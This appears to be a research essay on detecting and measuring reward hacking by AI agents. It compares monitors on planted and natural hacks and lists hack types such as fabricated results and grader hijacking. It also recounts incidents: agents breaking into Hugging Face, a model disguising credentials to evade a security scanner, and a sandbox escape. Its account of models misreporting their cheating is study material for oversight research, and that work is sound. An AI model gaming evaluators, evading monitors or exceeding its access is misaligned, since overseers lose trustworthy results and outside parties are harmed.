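| Success | Usually always or never against a given defence | None, because the cheat never ran | Often fails |
| Stated reasons | None | None from the agent | Often stated openly |
| Certainty of the label | High | Location certain, label checked | Someone has to judge |

Natural hacks often fail, and the failures are easy to overlook. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI safety institute MIRI, describes 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to BrowseComp, a web-search test. Only two succeeded. In the three RE-Bench task families where o3 had cheated, METR found far more cheating when it examined every run than when it looked only at high scores, because many attempts had failed. Researchers usually fix a script until it works, so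 scripted attacks include few such failures.

Natural hacks can be repetitive. MIRI reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of software repairs. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs came from looking up a known solution. Researchers writing attacks in advance would probably think of that hack, but few would think of what Opus 4.6 did in the BrowseComp runs, where it worked out which test it was taking, searched for the answers online and tried to decode them.

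The timing of hacks also varies. GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused its OpenAI key only after hours of failure, while o3 often planned to hack in its first response. Some agents cheat and then return to honest work. Gabor and colleagues saw Claude Code hard-code a few answers and then try to write a real solution, so a monitor that reads only the final program could miss the earlier hard-coding.

Many agents also explain what they are doing, which makes their hacks easier to find. In 2025, METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. Scripted attacks come with no such reasoning, so this classifier could do badly when tested on them and still work well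 on o3.

### How HackBench plants a hack

*Aligning Autoresearch* tests monitors on HackBench, a set of 169 runs that all contain hacks. The hacks are natural in 41 runs, and the researchers injected them in the other 128 because natural hacks were too rare and too similar to one another.

The agents, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, worked through a plain terminal on 13 long research tasks. The tasks included training a language model from scratch on a fixed compute budget, teaching an image classifier new classes without making it forget old ones, and improving a model that transcribes Persian and Bengali text. To find natural hacks, GPT-5.6 Sol read each run in eight pieces, and people then audited what it flagged.

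To inject a hack, the researchers start with the record of a real run, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and the terminal's output. GLM-5.2 inserts commands that carry out a chosen type of hack, then rewrites only the later output that those commands would have changed.

Suppose the lender's agent finished an honest run with an accuracy of 0.71. GLM-5.2 could insert a command that makes the evaluator skip 253 misclassified loans, then change the accuracy to 0.95 in the output that follows. It would also have to change the number of test loans from 1,000 to 747 wherever it appears later. If it missed one, a monitor could spot the mismatch without understanding the cheat.

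Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore checked that each altered record was consistent and that the inserted commands really were reward hacking. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed. The researchers knew exactly where the inserted commands were, but they still had to judge whether those commands counted as reward hacking.

The inserted commands never ran, so injected hacks have no success rate. The injection procedure also changes commands and outputs but apparently not the agent's reasoning, so the agent carries on as if nothing had happened. A real agent whose accuracy had just jumped from 0.71 to 0.95 would probably mention it or stop working.

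The researchers used eight types of hack:

| Type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Makes up results | Writes files that report a perfect score |
| Grader hijack | Alters the evaluator | Makes it keep the best random seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data | Adds the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves out bad results | Reports the best saved model when the task requires the last one |
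| Synthetic substitution | Swaps in something easier | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents old methods' saved predictions as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known features of the test data | Forces predictions to match the test set's balance of classes |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the score measures | Returns dummy text to make a language model seem faster |

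Overfitting and measurement exploits depend on the task, so monitoring for them requires knowing what honest progress would look like. In one task, the agent tries to improve how a simulated hopping robot learns from experience. A robot that stays upright without moving still collects about 1,000 points per attempt. The evaluator adds up those points correctly, so detecting the problem requires knowing that the robot is supposed to hop.

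Hacks are also hard to find because they take up so little of the transcript. The median run has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack, and its transcript is more than a million characters long. A few runs contain far more hacking, up to 383 commands, which raises the average to 7.8 hacking commands per run.

### What an F1 of 64.9 means

In the HackBench test, every command in the record has a number, and the monitor lists the numbers of the commands that make up the hack. Precision is the share of listed commands that really belong to the hack. Recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor lists. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

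F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a run contains one hacking command, and the monitor lists it along with one innocent command. The monitor's precision is 50 percent, its recall is 100 percent and its F1 is 67 percent. The researchers calculate these figures for each run and average them over all 169 runs. The table shows the three best monitors and the worst of the eight they tested.

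| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

An F1 of 64.9 could mean that Opus 5 usually finds the hack but lists one command too many, or that it is exactly right in about two-thirds of the runs and completely wrong in the rest. Its average recall of 72.6 percent narrows this down a little, because it means Opus 5 found at least part of the hack in about 73 percent of runs or more. A developer who just wants to know which runs to inspect may care more about that share than about the F1.

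However, HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. A monitor that flags a few commands in every run would raise a false alarm on every honest run.

Finding a hack also seems harder than checking one. The researchers trusted Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to check the injected hacks, presumably after telling them where to look. When the same models had to find hacks themselves, their F1 scores were only 52.5 and 50.9.

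The paper and its appendices report no separate scores for natural and injected hacks, and readers can infer little about the natural ones from the overall score. Injected hacks make up 76 percent of the runs, so Opus 5's overall score would fit an average of 70 on injected hacks and about 49 on natural ones, or 60 on injected hacks and about 80 on natural ones. The researchers have released the runs and labels, so someone else could rerun a monitor and calculate the two scores separately.

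Even that split might overstate how well the monitors perform, because the natural set contains only hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already flagged. Some hacks that it missed may be unlabelled in the supposedly honest runs that the researchers used for injection. If a monitor caught one of these, it would be counted as a false positive and lower the monitor's measured precision.

### Three detectors on the same programs

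Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors in EvilGenie, which uses much shorter material than HackBench: solutions to 154 hard programming problems.

- Hidden tests: the researchers held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
- File check: they flagged any change to the test files.
- Judge: a language model read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

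People then reviewed the flagged programs by hand and spot-checked some of the others.

On the 145 unambiguous problems, Codex hacked once (0.7 percent), Claude Code three times (2.1 percent) and Gemini CLI once (0.7 percent). The other nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The instructions for one allowed any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). On these nine problems, Codex hacked four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

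The researchers tested the judges on the 308 Codex and Claude programs. The table compares the detectors on those programs by F1 score, calculated from the paper's counts. Those counts imply 11 hacks, but the figure in the text is 12.

| Detector | Hacks found, out of 11 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 6 | 6 | 52% |
| File check | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 | 3 | 78% |

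These scores count whole programs rather than commands, so they aren't comparable with HackBench's. The file check caught Gemini's one edit to the test script, but Codex and Claude never changed the files it checks.

Hidden tests missed three hacks because the programs had failed the visible tests too, and two because the programs passed every test. Half of the programs they flagged were honest, and some of these had failed because they were too slow for a large hidden test or overlooked an unusual input.

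GPT-5 found all four hacks on the unambiguous problems, with one false alarm. It missed two hacks on the ambiguous problems. In both, the agent had deliberately matched a wrong test, but GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so the code would have looked like an ordinary mistake. These figures may overstate how well GPT-5 detects hacks, because people mainly checked flagged programs and would have missed most hacks that got past every detector.

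The definition of a hack affects the rates even more than the choice of detector. On 20.7 percent of the unambiguous problems, Claude Code wrote a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem. For example, one program computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, where the answer was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. Counting it as hacking would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1 to 22.8 percent.

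Gabor and colleagues note that model judges in ImpossibleBench were substantially worse at spotting cheating in larger software projects than in contest problems.

### What two methods can miss

METR compared its two detection methods, searching for high scores and having a model read the runs, on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks. The model alone found two more, and the score search alone found one.

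Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same formula works here:

estimated hacks = (found by the model × found by the score search) / found by both = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

METR knew of five hacks, so this suggests that about one more escaped both methods. The estimate is very rough with so few cases. It also assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently, and it will be too low if subtle hacks tend to escape both. METR concluded that its published counts could be significant underestimates.

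### Cases that need a judgement

METR counted o3's attempts to read nonexistent contest answers as reward hacking, because o3 may have learned the habit by cheating in training, but METR wasn't sure the label was right. o3 was trying to cheat if it thought it had found the grader's private answers, but it had only misunderstood the task if it thought METR had supplied them for it to use. A scripted attack would be unlikely to raise this problem, because its author would know there were no answers to read.

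METR left one task out of its count, and it was also unsure whether models had cheated on that task or merely forgotten its rule. The task limits the agent to a small set of operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but the scorer often failed to detect forbidden ones and gave very high scores. Researchers could check which forbidden operations the models use. A model that is cheating and has read the scorer should prefer operations that the scorer misses, while a model that forgot the rule should use them as often as equally useful ones that the scorer detects.

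For measurement purposes, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. By this standard, the forbidden operations are cheating even if the model forgot the rule, because they make the score misleading. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue.

Sometimes it takes an expert to say what the evaluator intended. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a target validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. As of April 2026, the public record credited four recent improvements to AI agents (METR, 2026). *Aligning Autoresearch* recounts that when METR (2026) studied how well agents do on this problem, some froze the model's weights or stopped training the moment it reached the target. METR needed the contest's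 human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate improvements.

These cases are hard to judge because stopping early is normally sensible in a race to a target, but the measured loss can fluctuate, so an agent may stop on a lucky check. Suppose a model isn't quite good enough, and each of ten checks has an independent 10 percent chance of falling below the target by luck. An agent that stops at the first success would then stop in 65 percent of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the model usually misses the target. To judge the stopping rule, the reader has to know how much the loss normally varies and how much margin the contest expects.

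HackBench lists a similar trick as a hack in its language-model task, where the reward stops rising once the model reaches a certain quality. A researcher could easily script the trick, but people could still disagree about whether it was cheating.

### Present and effective hacks

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an agent tried to cheat from whether the attempt could have worked. They trained a small coding agent to repair software and searched 2,499 of its runs for reward hacking. They call a hack "present" if the record contains enough evidence that the agent did it, and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score.

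For example, an agent may weaken a test that the grader later replaces with a clean copy, in which case the hack is present but not effective. If the grader keeps the weakened test, the hack is also effective. A present hack is roughly an attempt, but an effective hack is not necessarily a success, because the score might have been the same without it.

Simple rules flagged 546 of the runs, but model judges confirmed only 31 of those as hacking, or 5.7 percent. Most of the others were ordinary work, such as reading a project's history to find out when a bug appeared. Changing a test can also be legitimate, because an agent ought to update a test when the correct repair changes what the program should return. Kim and colleagues say that about five of their judgements on weakened tests were borderline.

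The paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the rate of attempts as 2.5 percent in one place and 3.07 percent in another, while 31 of 2,499 is 1.2 percent. It also reports that no hack was effective, but its appendix includes a case labelled as a confirmed effective hack. In that run, the agent downloaded the official fix for the bug it was working on, submitted code that did the same thing, and passed. Replacing the test files couldn't have prevented this.

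Even here, the agent may not have needed to cheat. It had already found an older change on the same subject in the project's history, which it was allowed to read, and that might have been enough. The researchers could find out by rerunning the task several times without network access.

The distinction is still useful for testing monitors. A monitor tested only on scripts that work hasn't been checked against failed attempts, which are common in natural runs.

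### Can monitors tested on planted hacks be trusted?

Poor performance on scripted or injected hacks is a good reason to distrust a monitor, especially with agents that don't announce what they are doing, but good performance is much weaker evidence that the monitor will work on natural hacks.

One reason is that natural hacks are often rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. They also report that METR's monitoring flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs and missed 16.7 percent of hacks. At those rates, a monitor would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so only 30 percent of its alarms would be real. If half of the runs contained hacks, as they might in a test set, 95 percent of its alarms would be real.

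Test sets can also be too easy. *Aligning Autoresearch* cites Martin and Roger (2026) and Jotautaitė and colleagues (2026), who found that existing tests may overestimate how well monitors work because their runs are fairly short and include few types of hack. HackBench has longer runs and more types, and its injected hacks may be harder to find than many natural ones because the agent never mentions them. But the researchers chose the eight types, so a high score wouldn't show that a monitor can recognise a new type of hack or settle a case like the NanoGPT one.

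Natural hacks may also change in response to the monitor. METR warns that penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A fixed set of planted hacks would not reveal this, because it would not change with the model's behaviour.

METR's MALT collection is a better basis for estimating a monitor's error rates. METR was already using models as monitors, and built the collection because it had no reliable labels to check them against. The collection includes natural hacks and many runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, as well as the prompted examples. Developers could use planted hacks to find out with little effort which hacks a monitor misses, then measure its error rates on hand-labelled natural runs from the agent they plan to use. Someone who knows the task should also read a random sample of the runs that the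 monitor passed, because a hack that no detector flags will otherwise count as honest work.

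## What do test results say about misbehaviour in real use?

A cheating rate from a test predicts the rate in real use only if the two have similar tasks, a similar share of tasks where the agent can cheat, similar prompts, and agents with similar beliefs about who is watching. They rarely match in all of these ways. Researchers usually choose test tasks where cheating is possible, so the rate across all ordinary work is probably much lower than most published rates. That lower rate does not apply when a developer leaves an agent alone with an evaluator it can edit, because those are the same conditions as in the test.

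### From 10 percent to 0.2 percent

Suppose researchers find that an agent cheats in 10 percent of test runs, and every workspace in the test has an editable evaluator. The lender gives the same agent 20,000 tasks a year. Most are jobs like updating a database or drafting a letter, and only 400 of them (2 percent) involve a score that the agent could tamper with. If the agent behaves as it did in the test, it will cheat in 40 tasks:

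rate in use = share of tasks with an opportunity × rate of cheating given an opportunity = 2% × 10% = 0.2%

The lender's head of risk might want the 0.2 percent. Whoever reads the overnight accuracy score should still use the 10 percent.

The expected number of cheats depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves as it did in the test. Half of the test tasks may have been hard, with the agent cheating in 18 percent of those and 2 percent of the routine ones. In that case, if only 40 of the lender's 400 tasks are hard, the expected number falls to about 14. The lender's tasks may also run ten times as long as the test did. If each stretch as long as a test run carries an independent 10 percent chance of cheating, the agent would be expected to cheat in about 65 percent of the 400 tasks.

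| The lender's 400 tasks | Tasks with cheating | Share of all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Just like the test | 40 | 0.2% |
| Mostly easier | 14 | 0.07% |
| Ten times as long | 261 | 1.3% |

For one agent and one test result, the highest estimate of misbehaviour in real use is 18 times the lowest. Differences in prompts could widen the range further, since Roth and colleagues cut cheating from about a third of runs to almost none with one specific sentence in the prompt.

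Even the 2 percent isn't fixed. It depends on what the agent can reach, and a more capable agent can reach more.

### Cheating in security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by hacking within stated limits. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked sometimes attempted to cheat, though no prompt suggested cheating. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

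Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the scoring software for the answer. One test was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. That fits the PostTrainBench results, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had similar scores but cheated at very different rates. The rates are lower bounds, because a language model checked the runs and may have missed some cheating.

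Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal cheating. They often failed to acknowledge an attempt, and described it as wrong less than half of the time, though some may have thought the action was allowed. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

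These rates don't apply to an agent asked to improve a lender's classifier. The models were trying to capture a flag, not improve a metric. The tasks also required them to break into systems, so permitted and forbidden actions were unusually similar, which could make violations more common than in ordinary coding. On the other hand, the tasks had explicit rules, which a bare instruction to improve a metric lacks. The finding about self-reports seems more likely to apply, since it doesn't depend much on how often models cheat.

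### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

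The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag as proof. Some of the flaws were impossible to exploit, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found that they could leave messages for each other in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this system to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

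Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer or tamper with it. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

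As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get past. The flags the agents already had would have been accepted, so they didn't need the break-in even to cheat.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, which was more than they could read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, but the messages support the general account well.

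### Is a test incident real-world behaviour?

The break-in at Hugging Face can reasonably be counted as a real-world event, since the servers were real and running evaluations is one of the things AI companies use their models for. The circumstances that set it off can also occur outside tests, because a customer can easily give an agent an impossible task, plenty of time and a score to reach.

The incident is much less useful for estimating how often agents misbehave for customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released.

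For statistical purposes, the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 independent observations, because the agents recruited and instructed one another. A single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. If the first few agents hadn't found a way to communicate, there might have been no attack at all. The experiment launched tens of thousands of agents.

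Another incident shows how much the rate of misbehaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with deliberate access to the internet, and that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, or about one in 120 million, and nothing else as serious.

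The two figures are compatible because the model had little opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts, while in AISI's test it had a hacking task, an open connection and no cyber safeguards. The tiny figure from the transcripts doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in real use, because the search covered evaluations, training and other internal records. It also depends on automated scans, and Anthropic's earlier search missed one of the four cases.

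Mythos 5 often said that the real people it attacked in a test were part of the test, but this may not fully explain the attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of AISI's test and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

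They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that can convince itself during a test that real people are simulated could do the same in real use.

### Evidence from actual use

Companies publish little about cheating in ordinary use, and what they do publish is easy to misread. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) gives two figures that look like deployment rates. Reviewers confirmed "metagaming" in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of internal Codex traffic, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

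Metagaming means reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work, beyond what the task mentions. A model can consider whether there are hidden tests and still write honest code. It can also rewrite a test without mentioning grading, as AISI's models often did when they cheated. The 0.01 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often Codex cheats. The two figures also aren't comparable with each other, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of turns, and they come from different models.

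The 0.25 percent rate from GPT-5.6 Sol's replayed coding tasks is closer to what the lender wants to know, but the tasks were OpenAI's own, and the rate includes much more than reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that the company's tests had missed. During limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods, staff saw enough unwanted behaviour to suspend access. In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to recover them from the evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised the login credential it was using so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and openly explained that this was the purpose.

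In another case, staff told the model to post its results from the NanoGPT speedrun only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results there. It broke the staff's instructions but did not fake its score, because its improvement to the training method was genuine. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so a safety test would have counted their lack of persistence or skill as good behaviour.

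OpenAI doesn't say how often these failures occur, but it reports that when it built new tests from them and improved the model's results on those tests, the model's behaviour in real use improved too. This is some evidence that tests can predict behaviour in real use if their tasks are taken from it.

The fullest account of agents improving a metric in real use comes from Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes applying Karpathy's autoresearch method to book recommendations over twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. The agents could see the evaluator's output but couldn't change its code, and the paper reports no tampering.

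One of the two systems sorts millions of books into groups, then into smaller groups within those, and so on. Its score was a weighted average of how similar the books in a group are at the first three levels:

score = 0.5 × level 1 + 0.3 × level 2 + 0.2 × level 3

The agent found it could raise the score by allowing more groups, since smaller groups contain more similar books. At the deeper levels of the hierarchy, this left groups of one book each, which are useless to someone browsing. The engineers restricted the hierarchy and added another measure of whether the groups were usable. In 15 runs, the agent never met the targets for similarity, consistent genre and group size all at once.

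Chandran and colleagues complain that the agent never asked whether it had the right metric or whether its targets were feasible. Locking the evaluator couldn't have helped, because the number was correct. The agent's behaviour was closer to that of the boat that circled for points than to that of an agent editing the evaluation script. Still, the engineers lost time to it, and they caught it by looking at the groups.

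By contrast, the agent in the other system once noticed, while working on something else, that the recommendations covered only about 17 percent of the books, and it designed a way to include the rest. Nobody had asked for this, and it didn't raise the score. So an agent that doesn't question its metric may still notice what its users need, at least if it can see the relevant figures.

The Amazon agents also ignored written rules. The instructions for the book groups said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed and that the agent shouldn't try it again. The agent tried this at least six more times across several runs, so a prohibition that works in a short test may be less reliable over twelve weeks.

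### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes all of these comparisons harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of episodes in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

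A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company linked Mythos 5.2's awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

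A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Tests could understate how often a model cheats in real use, because it may behave better when it thinks it is being checked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, where nobody had planted a trap. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a benchmark full of recognisable traps could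 make a model look more honest than it is.

Awareness of being tested could also make the rate of misbehaviour higher in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six responded less appropriately to things like warnings and restrictions in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

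Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose made the results substantially worse. The models' behaviour therefore seems to depend on what they think the testers want. A model that thinks the testers are measuring honesty will take care to behave well, while one that thinks they are measuring skill may try to get the highest score by any means.

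Suppose an agent cheats in 2 percent of runs when it thinks the test is about honesty, in 20 percent when it thinks the test is about skill, and in 8 percent in real use. If it thinks the test is about honesty in nine runs out of ten and about skill in the rest, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 3.8 percent. If it thinks the test is about honesty in only one run out of ten, they will measure 18.2 percent. They can't correct for this without knowing what the agent believed.

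If the lender compares two agents that have the same opportunities to cheat at work, the share of tasks that offer an opportunity cancels out, so their ranking in tests should be more reliable than their rates. The ranking may still be wrong, because the agent with the lower rate may just be better at spotting tests.

### A better experiment

A new version of Atinafu and Cohen's experiment could use about as many runs as their 3,840 and answer much more.

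| Arm | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Researchers run 12 different cheats on each of 10 tasks | 120 |
| Natural | Four models attempt 100 tasks twice under each of four prompts | 3,200 |
| Honest editing | The same models each repair a real bug in the evaluators of the 100 tasks | 400 |

The models should be current ones from different developers, including at least one strong open model. The four prompts would be:

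- "Raise the test accuracy"
- the same, with a sentence on what the classifier is for
- the same as the first, with a ban on editing the evaluator or training on test answers
- the same as the first, with a line saying that the task is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour

Comparing the last prompt with the first would show how far each model changes its behaviour when it knows what the test is about.

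A hundred tasks may seem excessive when the original study had three. But repeated runs on one task tend to turn out alike, so they add less information than their number suggests. A standard approximation is:

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number on each task, and *ρ* is how alike runs on the same task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each model would make 200 runs under each prompt. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten tasks with 20 runs each give as much information as about 30 independent runs, while 100 tasks with two runs each give as much as about 154. If the model never cheats in these runs, the upper limit on its cheating rate is about 11 percent with ten tasks and 2.4 percent with 100.

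In every run, the researchers should compute the true score with a trusted copy of the evaluator kept outside the workspace, save every edit, and record file access at the operating-system level. People who don't know which model or prompt produced each run should then read all the flagged runs and a random sample of the others, counting attempts and successes separately. The researchers could also replay each attempt with the evaluator locked to see which ones the lock would have stopped.

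The honest-editing runs would show the detector's false-alarm rate, which the original control couldn't. If the detector flags none of the 400 repairs, its false-alarm rate on such edits is probably below 1 percent, provided the repairs are varied enough. The paper should report results separately for each model, prompt and task, because an average could hide differences between them.

To apply the test results to real use, a company would need to know how often its agents could cheat. It could take a random sample of 1,000 real tasks, with its users' permission, and count those with a score the agent could alter. If it found 20, the estimated share would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1 percent.

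The company could then check the prediction against real use. If the agent cheats in 5 percent of the natural runs, the company should find about 20 cheats in the records of 400 real tasks where the agent could have altered its score. Finding only five would be very unlikely by chance, and would mean that the agent cheats less in real use or that its cheating there is harder to spot.
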